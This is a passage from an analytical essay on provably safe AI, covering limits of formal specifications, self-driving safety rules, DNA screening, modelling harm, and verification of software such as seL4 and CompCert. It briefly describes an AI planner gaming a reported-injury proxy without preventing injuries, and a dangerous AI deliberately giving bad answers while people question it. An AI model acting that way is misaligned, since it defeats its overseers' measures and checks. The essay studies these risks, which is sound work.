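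Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the general problem, which economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure that tracks something well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once somebody optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a strong planner will work under it. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it can then stop optimising. This helps less if the planner also has an open-ended goal, such as the fastest possible delivery. An operator could instead pick at random among the approved plans, which brings the risk back down to about 0.01% but makes deliveries slower.

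Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compared 2.2 million short, randomly generated programs with hostile ones. A simple gatekeeper ran each random program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not performed a forbidden operation. About 1.6% of the programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could establish were unsafe, and a run of 128 steps caught all of them. Each hostile program targeted a particular gatekeeper by computing that gatekeeper's verdict on the program and then doing the opposite. Seven gatekeepers designed to give a verdict without running the program for the full time allowed were wrong about their own adversary at every time limit. A gatekeeper's record on random programs therefore did not predict its performance against a hostile one. An AI planner that optimises without malice probably falls between the random and hostile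 programs.

None of this favours testing over proof, because a planner that only has to pass tests can exploit mistakes in both the controller and the model, while a sound proof leaves only mistakes in the model to exploit. But it does mean that nobody should rely on an ε measured on ordinary plans when a powerful optimiser selects the plans.

### What stating an assumption is worth

Dickson wrote that advocates of provably safe AI mostly believe in proofs that can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe, a supporter, replied that this was neither accurate nor fair, because a specification can itself state the probability of a harmful outcome. The reply to critiques also rejects the idea that the only options are complete certainty and mere estimates. Its example is a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

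They are right about the 2024 definition, which allows such bounds. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper better. But his main argument still holds, because a proven bound of 1% depends on the same assumptions as a proven bound of zero. In the earlier example, replacing the zero with 1% would raise the limit on total risk from 6% to 7%. Dickson also said it would be "much more reasonable" to claim to offer only rough estimates, so part of the dispute is about whether a number that depends on a model should be called a "guarantee".

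The supporters' best point about the model is that it can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts the temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 45. Engineers can therefore reduce m by making the model less specific, although a system that has to allow for more possibilities will usually be able to do less. The reply also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in simulation. Its designers couldn't easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most people. This shows that crude models can be good enough for impressive performance. It is weaker evidence about safety, because nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error and the robot only lost a point when it misjudged a ball.

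Their most general reply is that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but it doesn't show that all strategies are equally likely to fail because of a false belief. Somebody who puts a steel fence between the robot and the workers assumes that the fence is stronger than the robot, which is much easier to check than a theory of how people move. Strategies have to be compared one assumption at a time, which is possible only if people have written the assumptions down.

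Writing them down helps developers compare ways to reduce risk. For the developer with failure chances of 3%, 2% and 1%, halving the chance of a wrong model would lower the limit by 1.5 points, while halving the chance of a faulty implementation would lower it by only 0.5. A regulator who doubts the 3% can hire somebody to investigate it, but has much less to investigate when a developer reports only a risk of 5%.

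Engineers can also monitor a stated assumption while the system runs. When a guarantee holds only under certain conditions, somebody should check those conditions, and the proof provides a list of what to measure. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought monitoring was an excellent idea but wrote that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

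A stated assumption can protect even against causes that nobody foresaw, if they affect a quantity in the model. The warehouse robot's designer did not think about mops, but a monitor that measures every step would still detect slides on water, oil or spilled grain. Stated assumptions help little with whatever the designers left out of the model. The robot's model contained no people, so no such monitor would have noticed the woman leaning over the line.

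The failure chances of 3%, 2% and 1% also come from judgement, and no theorem improves them. Hatfield-Dodds therefore reasonably asks why, if most of the work lies in judging the assumptions, people shouldn't do that directly and skip the proof. That would be sensible for some systems, but a proof is worth the trouble when the assumptions are few and measurable and the reasoning from them to safety is too long for people to do reliably. For example, a team can discuss whether a chip's sensors work, but the chip might execute too many sequences of instructions for the team to consider each one.

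### Safe programs that nobody can certify

Some critics think mathematics rules out provably safe AI. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, observed that many popular summaries presented this as proof that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. Papers from 2026 prove related limits in more detail and make clear why this popular reading is wrong. If it were correct, there would be little reason to fund formal verification.

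Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each may run. The rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper has a rulebook of permitted programs, and each entry needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such rulebook, however long, includes every program that obeys the rule and none that breaks it.

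The proof uses the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and opens the safe if M ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. If a perfect rulebook existed, anyone could find out whether M stops by running M while searching for a certificate that the new program is safe, because either M would stop or the certificate would turn up. Turing showed that no method can do this for every M, so there is no perfect rulebook.

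A short program can therefore be very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle gives the example of one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains unproved. The program would have passed every test so far, and a certificate of its safety would also prove the conjecture.

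One can also directly construct a safe program that a given rulebook leaves out. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook included this program, the program would find a certificate and open the safe, so a rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't include it. The search then goes on forever and the program does no harm. Adding a special entry for this program doesn't help, because the enlarged rulebook leaves out another program built in the same way.

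Better AI does not remove the limit. Kang and Kim call "this program never opens the safe" a Π₁ statement, a claim about every case that no single case can establish. "This program can open the safe" is a Σ₁ statement, which one example can prove. They prove that any AI that searches for such examples, and gives up after a number of attempts fixed by some computable rule, will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. Training the AI on every known exploit would help it find more exploits sooner, but its failure to find one would still not prove a program safe. These limits strictly apply to machines with unlimited memory, but a real computer has far too many states to check one by one.

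Hasan also claims that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity, but the theorem in the paper does not support this. The complexity of a piece of data here is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem establishes only that, for large enough n, no fixed verifier can prove of any record both that it complies with the policy and that its complexity exceeds n. The obstacle is proving the complexity. Suppose a car's log contains ten million irregular speed readings, and the policy is that none may exceed 50 kilometres an hour. A computer can confirm that the log complies by checking each reading, without knowing the log's complexity.

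None of these theorems rules out proving that a particular program is safe. The warehouse robot's proof covers infinitely many paths in a few lines. Kang and Kim advise building any system that contains an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. It admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Rejecting the Goldbach program would inconvenience few users.

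A gatekeeper loses more by this when its list is cruder. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, using methods that classify a program as safe or unsafe only on conclusive evidence. They classified 98.2% of the programs and made no errors. In a collection of small abstract machines, a much cruder rule, which rejects anything that contains the forbidden operation, admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. Developers who want certificates for large systems will need better rules than that, or will have to give up many safe designs.

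The theorems therefore support the critics less than they may seem to. As with proof-carrying code, incompleteness makes the gatekeeper reject some useful programs but never makes it approve a dangerous one. Dangerous programs get through because the model, the specification or the implementation is wrong, and designing for verifiability does not by itself ensure that any of these is right. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in the theorems is a specified event and not a model of harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an idea as ambiguous as harm must be incomplete, and proposes physical limits that hold whatever the software does.

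Designing for verifiability can make the specification worse. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require a program to do something visible, such as publish a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can confirm that it did. Such a rule is easier to certify than "never cause harm" but further from what people want, because a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

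## Whether the world and harm can be modelled well enough

A rule that forbids harm itself needs a model of the world and a definition of harm, and both are much better in some fields than in others. Driving is hard to model, DNA synthesis is harder, and human behaviour is the hardest of the three. For each, it helps to ask what people have modelled, what they count as harm, and what a proof would leave out.

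### Two cars in one lane

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that makes self-driving systems. One rule is not to hit anyone from behind, which the paper turns into a formula for how far back a car must stay.

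Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed v and the front car at speed u. The front car may brake at any rate up to B. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is how far the front car travels before stopping.

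Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and acceleration is 2 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 5 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 39.06, or about 41.3 metres.

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must brake. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, wrote the rule in a formal language and used a theorem prover to show that two cars travelling in the same direction never collide. Like the warehouse robot's proof, theirs relies on an invariant, which is that if both cars started braking now, the rear car as gently as the rule permits and the front car as hard as the model permits, the rear car would still stop behind the front one.

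This is a good world model because it covers every mixture of braking and accelerating within the stated limits, without having to predict what the other driver will do. But if the front car has better brakes than the model allows for and slows at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 49.1 metres, and a car following at 41.3 metres is no longer guaranteed to avoid a crash. In the worst case, it hits the stationary front car at about 32 kilometres an hour. If its own brakes manage 6 m/s² instead of 5, it stops about three and a half metres short.

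Strauss and Mitsch also generated monitors that compare successive measurements with the model. If the front car slows by 1 metre per second within a tenth of a second, a monitor can correctly report that the proof no longer applies, but the rear car would already be nearly 8 metres too close.

Assuming stronger brakes makes the model safer but slows traffic. The table assumes that every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap at 25 metres a second.

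| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 41.3 m | 1,970 |
| 10 m/s² | 49.1 m | 1,680 |
| No limit | 80.4 m | 1,060 |

In the bottom row, a car treats every car ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Since a car can't know how hard the one in front can brake, they want regulators to choose reasonable limits.

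The safe gap depends on the road as well as the brakes. If the rear car is on ice and can slow at only 1 m/s², while the front car has reached dry road, the safe gap is about 312 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that few people would want a car that always prepared for the worst surface. It suggests dividing driving conditions into small regions and proving safety separately for each. The car must then identify which region it is in, but black ice is hard to see.

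*SafeCast* (2025) describes a traffic forecasting system that estimates the limits from how nearby vehicles have been moving, partly to avoid excessive caution. This should allow smaller gaps between vehicles. But a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes may still brake hard when a child runs into the road.

### Blame and crashes

A car that follows RSS can still be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with other vehicles on every side, which can do nothing to stop them from driving into it. A car would have to stay parked to avoid all such positions.

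RSS is meant to prove that a self-driving car never causes a crash. Its definition of "cause" formalises the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to hurt others. If every road user followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no crashes. On real roads, where not everyone does, RSS guarantees only that the car won't be to blame for a crash. It also requires the car to avoid crashes that others would cause, if it can do so without causing another. But a crash can injure people just as badly when another driver is at fault, and a fleet that is never to blame could still crash often if its habits confused the drivers around it.

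Blame also depends on the model used to assign it. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that generates crashes for testing self-driving cars. In one set of tests, its developers found that a driver following the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model could have prevented 97.1% of crashes, while a driver following another reference model could have prevented only 79.7%. A manufacturer and an injured passenger might therefore each find a respectable model that supports their side.

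The proof takes measured gaps and speeds as given, so it doesn't cover the sensors that measure them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They think roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving could validate the sensors to this standard, because at least two independent subsystems would detect each object. As with the two pedestrian detectors in fog, this works only if the subsystems fail independently. The proof also deliberately excludes some events. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, labels one such exclusion "no comet".

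Companies have begun to use RSS in vehicles. Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* reports that Volkswagen's self-driving van uses a Mobileye driving policy based on RSS, and Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* calls RSS one of two safety frameworks underlying its robotaxi system. Mobileye (2026) also says that TÜV SÜD, a German certification body, recommended its safety management system in March 2026. These reports are evidence that companies find the rules practical, but they don't show how often the cars crash.

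### A list of pathogens

A DNA synthesiser is easier to model than a road, because it takes in a string of letters and makes the corresponding molecule. The molecule's effects inside a person are much harder to model, and Dickson used them as his main example of a threat too complex for proof.

He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, unusually simple cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if they were all this simple, simulating them for five years would take nearly five billion billion times as much computation. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. Google scientists who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced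 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes.

One commenter replied that nobody had proposed this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine only has to recognise forbidden sequences, and its designers can include smallpox among them without simulating a body.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose both. They mention the synthesiser among the easy early projects, but they also describe a "bioengineering agent" that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. The agent's world model would cover the relationship between molecular structure and disease, and the agent would also have to approve sequences that are good for human health. The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, since that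 depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to observe. Dickson's objection applies strongly to the agent but only weakly to the synthesiser.

The synthesiser's proof would define harm as making something on the list, so it would not cover dangers that aren't on it. In 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that the software used to screen DNA orders had missed some potentially dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. A proof that a machine obeys its list could be valid and still not help in such a case. The designers could forbid anything that resembles a listed sequence, but they would have to decide how much resemblance counts, and a broad rule would block more harmless research.

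Omohundro's scheme, in which a synthesiser makes only sequences that a biosafety board has signed, avoids this problem. The synthesiser won't make an unfamiliar dangerous sequence, because the board hasn't signed it. But a laboratory that wants to test 1,000 variants of an enzyme needs 1,000 signatures, and a board that can clear ten a day would take 100 working days to provide them. If the board hurried, it would make more mistakes, and a proof that the machine makes only signed sequences would not reveal them.

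### People as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues would model people by listing what someone might do without assigning probabilities, as they do for other things whose probabilities are unknown. They call this nondeterminism, which here does not mean randomness. RSS treats the front driver the same way, allowing for any braking rate up to the limit.

Guaranteeing that a robot will stop before it reaches a person can take a lot of caution. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres a second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 2 metres and 1.5 seconds to stop. If a worker can run towards it at 3 metres a second, she covers 4.5 metres in that time. To stop with a metre to spare, the robot must never move at full speed within 7.5 metres of her, a circle of about 177 square metres. Ten workers whose circles don't overlap would rule out full speed on about 88%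 of a floor of 2,000 square metres. If the designers assume that nobody moves faster than 1.5 metres a second, the figure falls to 43%, but the proof no longer holds if somebody runs.

Most of the workers are probably standing at their benches and intend to stay there. A probabilistic model could represent this, but a nondeterministic one can't.

Even this much caution can't keep the robot a metre away from everyone, because a worker can still walk up to it after it stops. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) describes the same problem with a robot that must never hit a wall. If the world model doesn't rule out moving walls, an analysis tool can find a case in which a wall moves and hits the robot, and will report that no robot could meet the specification. Engineers can fix this by adding to the model that walls don't move. But people do move, so engineers have to weaken the specification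 instead, perhaps by requiring only that the robot never hits anyone while it is moving. As in RSS, the guarantee then rules out only contact for which the robot would be to blame.

Limits on speed work because bodies obey physics, but it is much harder to limit what somebody might do after reading a message. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a headache that he could take ibuprofen. He may take one tablet or swallow the whole packet. A verifier that had to rule out harm after every possible reaction would reject this answer and almost any other. The designers would have to exclude some reactions as unreasonable, as the RSS driving model excludes very hard braking. That is easier to accept for healthy adults than for children or people in distress, and the chatbot often can't tell who is reading.

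Misinformation is even harder to model. As Dickson points out, the reader may post the chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know whose mind to model. Checking whether each statement is true would not be enough, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody shows it out of context.

### Why harm is hard to define

For driving and DNA synthesis, engineers can replace harm with something narrower, such as a crash the car is to blame for or a match to a list of hazardous sequences. A general assistant needs a broader definition. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one as a starting point. It compares the outcome with a default, so whether an outcome counts as harm can depend on which default is chosen.

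Suppose a medical AI recommends a drug that saves a patient's life but destroys her hearing, when another drug would have saved both. If the default is no treatment, the AI didn't harm her, since she would otherwise have died, but if the default is what a competent doctor would have prescribed, the AI did harm her. A better model of the human body would not settle which default to use, because people can agree on what happened to her and still disagree about that. Dalrymple and colleagues add that harm is vague, so people disagree about borderline cases even when they know all the facts. An honest review that ends a musician's career might be such a case.

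Developers could try to learn the definition of harm from people's choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data usually fit several accounts of what people want. A woman who always takes the lift may enjoy it, have a bad knee or not know where the stairs are, and all three explanations predict the same choices until the lift breaks down. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by criticising proposed definitions and finding cases where two of them disagree, although people would still have to decide those cases.

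Even if Young is right that any definition of harm must be incomplete, a specification can still be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available to the system. The rules given to a chess program omit almost everything people care about, but this does no harm as long as the program can only choose moves.

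The danger that a proxy for harm will stop tracking the harm grows with what a planner can do. Suppose the workers in a large warehouse suffer 100 injuries a year and report 90 of them. The two numbers have risen and fallen together for years, so the owner tells an AI planner to reduce reported injuries on a budget of £900. Preventing an injury costs £1,000. Making the reporting form more tedious costs £10 for each additional injury that goes unreported. The planner can therefore eliminate all 90 reports without preventing any injuries. The number of reports was a good proxy for injuries until the planner had a way to reduce reports without reducing injuries.

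*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower limit on how much information about what people value a written reward must contain for an AI to maximise it safely. A simpler case shows why such a limit exists. Suppose 1,000 features of the world matter, each has one acceptable and one ruinous setting, and knowing the right setting for one feature reveals nothing about the others. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations is acceptable, so instructions that reliably pick it out must contain at least 1,000 bits, one for each feature.

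The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Real values are much more regular, so someone who knows that poisoning one lake is bad can infer that poisoning another is bad too. People may therefore need to write down much less than the theorem suggests. The theorem also concerns a system that maximises its reward, and the objective needs less detail if the system can reach only a few outcomes. Both points favour giving an AI a narrow task and few powers over trying to write down everything people care about.

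### Does dangerous planning prove that a model exists?

Dalrymple and colleagues have a general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. In many of the worst scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans very reliably. If AI can become powerful enough to do this, they argue, it is reasonable to assume that people can create sufficiently accurate world models.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that supports part of this argument. They considered an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n steps in sequence. It need not be perfect, but for every goal it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They showed how to recover a world model by observing which actions the agent chooses for different goals. If P is the true probability that an action leads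 from one state to another, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method works by giving the agent choices. Suppose you want to know how often a warehouse lift jams. You offer the agent two goals, one that it achieves if the lift jams at most k times in the next 100 uses, and another that it achieves if the lift jams more often. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying k and seeing where the agent switches goals, you can estimate how often the lift jams.

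If n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the recovered estimate of a 50% chance is within about 7.5 percentage points of the truth. For a 1-in-1,000 chance, the error can be as much as 4.7 in 1,000, nearly five times the probability. To guarantee an estimate of that smaller chance within 10% of its true value, the agent would have to be equally good at goals with more than 220,000 steps. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions at all. Safety often depends on these transitions. For example, a planner that ignores a 1-in-1,000 chance of crushing someone can still deliver nearly all of its parcels.

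The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that the environment has finitely many states and never changes its rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events such as death, so the theorem doesn't cover a world in which people can die. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the required competence, so the result may hold for less competent agents than the proof requires.

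Even without these assumptions, an attacker and a verifier would need different knowledge. Someone trying to sink a ship needs to find only one weak plate in the hull, while an inspector certifying it has to know about every plate. An attacker can also try something and adjust based on the result. A dangerous AI might therefore need an accurate model only of its intended route of attack. Extracting a model from such an AI would also be risky, because it could deliberately make bad choices while people were questioning it, and the theorem would then not apply.

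A verifier has an advantage over an attacker because its model can be vague. The RSS formula needs only an upper limit on how hard the front car can brake, whereas an attacker may need to know exactly when that car will brake. The argument from dangerous planning is therefore strongest in areas like driving, where loose limits are enough, and weakest for systems like chatbots, where they rule out nearly everything the system could do.

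In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use. They distinguish what a model needs for its task from what it needs for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward but differ in a detail that makes one dangerous, and a model trained to predict rewards may discard that detail. In one example, a robot approaches an obstacle that has passed out of view. Its model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, and the planner takes that path.

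They add that planners, like the one in the warehouse, tend to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argued that a driving simulator may predict crashes accurately for one driving policy but fail for a new one that occasionally does something strange, because nobody modelled how human drivers react to such behaviour.

### Results that would settle the dispute

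In driving, a company could publish the limits on braking and reaction times that its proof assumes before its cars go into service. Independent investigators would then record every time a driver or a road broke those limits, and examine every crash, whoever was to blame. If the fleet crashed clearly less often than comparable unverified cars on the same roads, without slowing the traffic, the supporters would have shown that the model is good enough. If it crashed just as often, mostly because of broken assumptions or other people's mistakes, the critics would be right that the proof covers too little of the danger.

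The narrow proposal for DNA needs to be tested on real machines. Experts with full access to a manufactured synthesiser would try to make it produce a harmless sequence that is on its list of forbidden sequences. If they failed, that would be good evidence for the proof. The broader proposal needs a test of the biological model, which would set upper limits on the risk of sequences that biologists understand well but the model's developers had never seen. Dickson would be wrong if those limits were never too low and most of the harmless sequences still passed, and right if the model missed a dangerous sequence or could avoid doing so only by rejecting nearly everything.

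To test whether harm to people can be modelled well enough, designers could start with a chatbot that explains common medicines to adults. They would publish their definition of harm and the set of patient reactions they allow for. Another AI would then search for the worst answers that the verifier approves, and doctors who hadn't seen the definition would judge those answers before any patient read them. The designers could correct the definition after each failure and try again. They would succeed if the doctors eventually found nothing harmful, patients' reactions stayed within the published set, and the chatbot still answered most questions. If every correction led to a new kind of harmful answer, or the only version that passed refused to discuss even common medicines such as ibuprofen, it would be unreasonable to expect a guarantee for an assistant that talks to anyone about any subject.

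## What formal proofs have achieved in software and in neural networks

Software is a good test of whether a proof removes risk or only moves it. People wrote every line of a program, so they can describe it exactly, and they can attack it millions of times without hurting anyone. Researchers have looked for bugs in verified programs for about fifteen years and have found some, nearly all in places the proofs did not cover.

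### A kernel and what its proof assumes

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other, so one bug in it can expose everything on the computer. seL4 is a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a machine-checked proof that seL4's code behaves exactly as specified for every input.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who built the proof, reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that they found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of them through testing and early use. A team that stopped at testing would probably have shipped the other 144, so the proof removed risk. But it took about 20 person-years, or more than two person-years for every thousand lines of code.

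Klein and colleagues listed what they assumed was correct: the compiler that translates C into machine instructions, some hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the machine, and the hardware. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein proved that the compiled instructions match the C code for one type of processor, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler.

Software proofs still relied on assumptions about the hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that steal secrets from other programs by exploiting how processors guess which instructions come next. The attacker learns the secret by timing the computer's responses. A proof that covers only the result of each instruction can't rule out an attack that depends on how long the instructions take.

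### Professional attackers and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a more realistic trial in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and professional hackers tried to take them over. Kevin Hartnett reports in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) that the hackers could easily take control of Little Bird before the rebuild. Afterwards, they had six weeks and started with access to one part of the onboard computer, but they couldn't reach the flight controls.

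Most of the helicopter's software had not been formally verified. The engineers put it into separate compartments and relied on seL4 to keep them apart, so a hacker who took over the camera program could control only the camera. Omohundro's plan for protected infrastructure works the same way.

The trial is good evidence that the rebuilt helicopter was much harder to break into. It is weaker evidence of how much proof contributed, because the engineers also redesigned the system, and nobody gave a second team the same time and money to secure it by ordinary means. Like any test, the six weeks of failed attacks could also have missed weaknesses. An attacker with more time, or one who attacked the hardware, might have succeeded.

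### Where the bugs were

CompCert is a C compiler from 2005. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying realistic software. CompCert's central theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the original C program should.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues compared CompCert with ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and checked whether the outputs matched. A mismatch meant that at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong code without warning at least once.

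CompCert's wrong code came from parts that its developers had not verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* summarises the result as no bugs in the verified optimisation passes and some in the unverified front end, which reads the source code. After the developers fixed those bugs, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for more wrong code and found none, which they could not say of any other compiler.

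They also found a fault in CompCert's model of the processor. The compiler sometimes wrote an instruction with a number too large for the 16 bits available, and the proof did not rule this out because the model set no limit on the number's size. No harm resulted, because the assembler, a separate program that handles the last step of the translation, rejected the instruction. The theorem would have held even if the assembler had accepted it.

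Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with each other even when some crash, and such systems are hard to get right. The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the network, the disk and other programs, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

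Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. The proofs covered these protocols, which are the hardest part to design. The bugs elsewhere were still serious. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong answers, and one system went wrong if the network delivered the same message twice, which real networks sometimes do. Fonseca and colleagues then wrote tests aimed at the assumptions behind the proofs, and these tests automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. This supports the claim that writing assumptions down makes them easier to check.

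*Lean proved this program was correct*, a report from 2026, describes the same pattern in a program that AI wrote and verified. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression software zlib, and proved in the Lean language that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A programmer then removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, and set a Claude agent to attack it over a weekend. The agent relied mostly on fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of strange inputs to make it crash. After nearly 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere.

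One bug was in the code that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. If a tiny file's header gave the size of its data as several exabytes, the program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a malicious file set n to 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. Every version of Lean up to that time had this bug.

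The theorem about compression is also weaker than it sounds, since a program that copied files unchanged would satisfy it. Lean-zip's developers proved other results, including some about the compression format, but this theorem alone does not establish that the files get any smaller.

In the sum b + m + s + i from the discussion of residual risk, these engineers brought b, the risk inside the proof, close to zero. As the critics predicted, the remaining bugs were in the model, the specification and the implementation. But the record doesn't support the critics' claim that proof only moves the problem around. The bugs that disappeared from seL4, CompCert and the three protocols did not turn up somewhere else, and most of the remaining bugs would have been there without any proof.

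### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Verifying a million-line program at seL4's rate would take about 2,300 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the program's length, and few software owners would pay for that.

AI has made proofs much easier to write. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) covered a benchmark called CLEVER, on which the AI methods of the time "all struggle to achieve full verification". About a year later, in the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which Tegmark supervised, Yao gave GPT-5.4 tools for searching Lean's library and up to 50 attempts at each of 423 specifications. The model produced verified programs for 95% of them. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because CLEVER also requires the AI to write the specification.

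Companies that sell verification report large savings in labor. Theorem, a start-up, says its AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another with about two days of human work. It estimates that the translation would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert at Galois was surprised that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone, though it still needed him as a project manager.

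Proofs also take work to maintain. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. He had not changed the code and it was still correct, but the newest version of the prover could no longer confirm this. He expected the repair to take several days, put it off for years, and finally gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells the tools in question.

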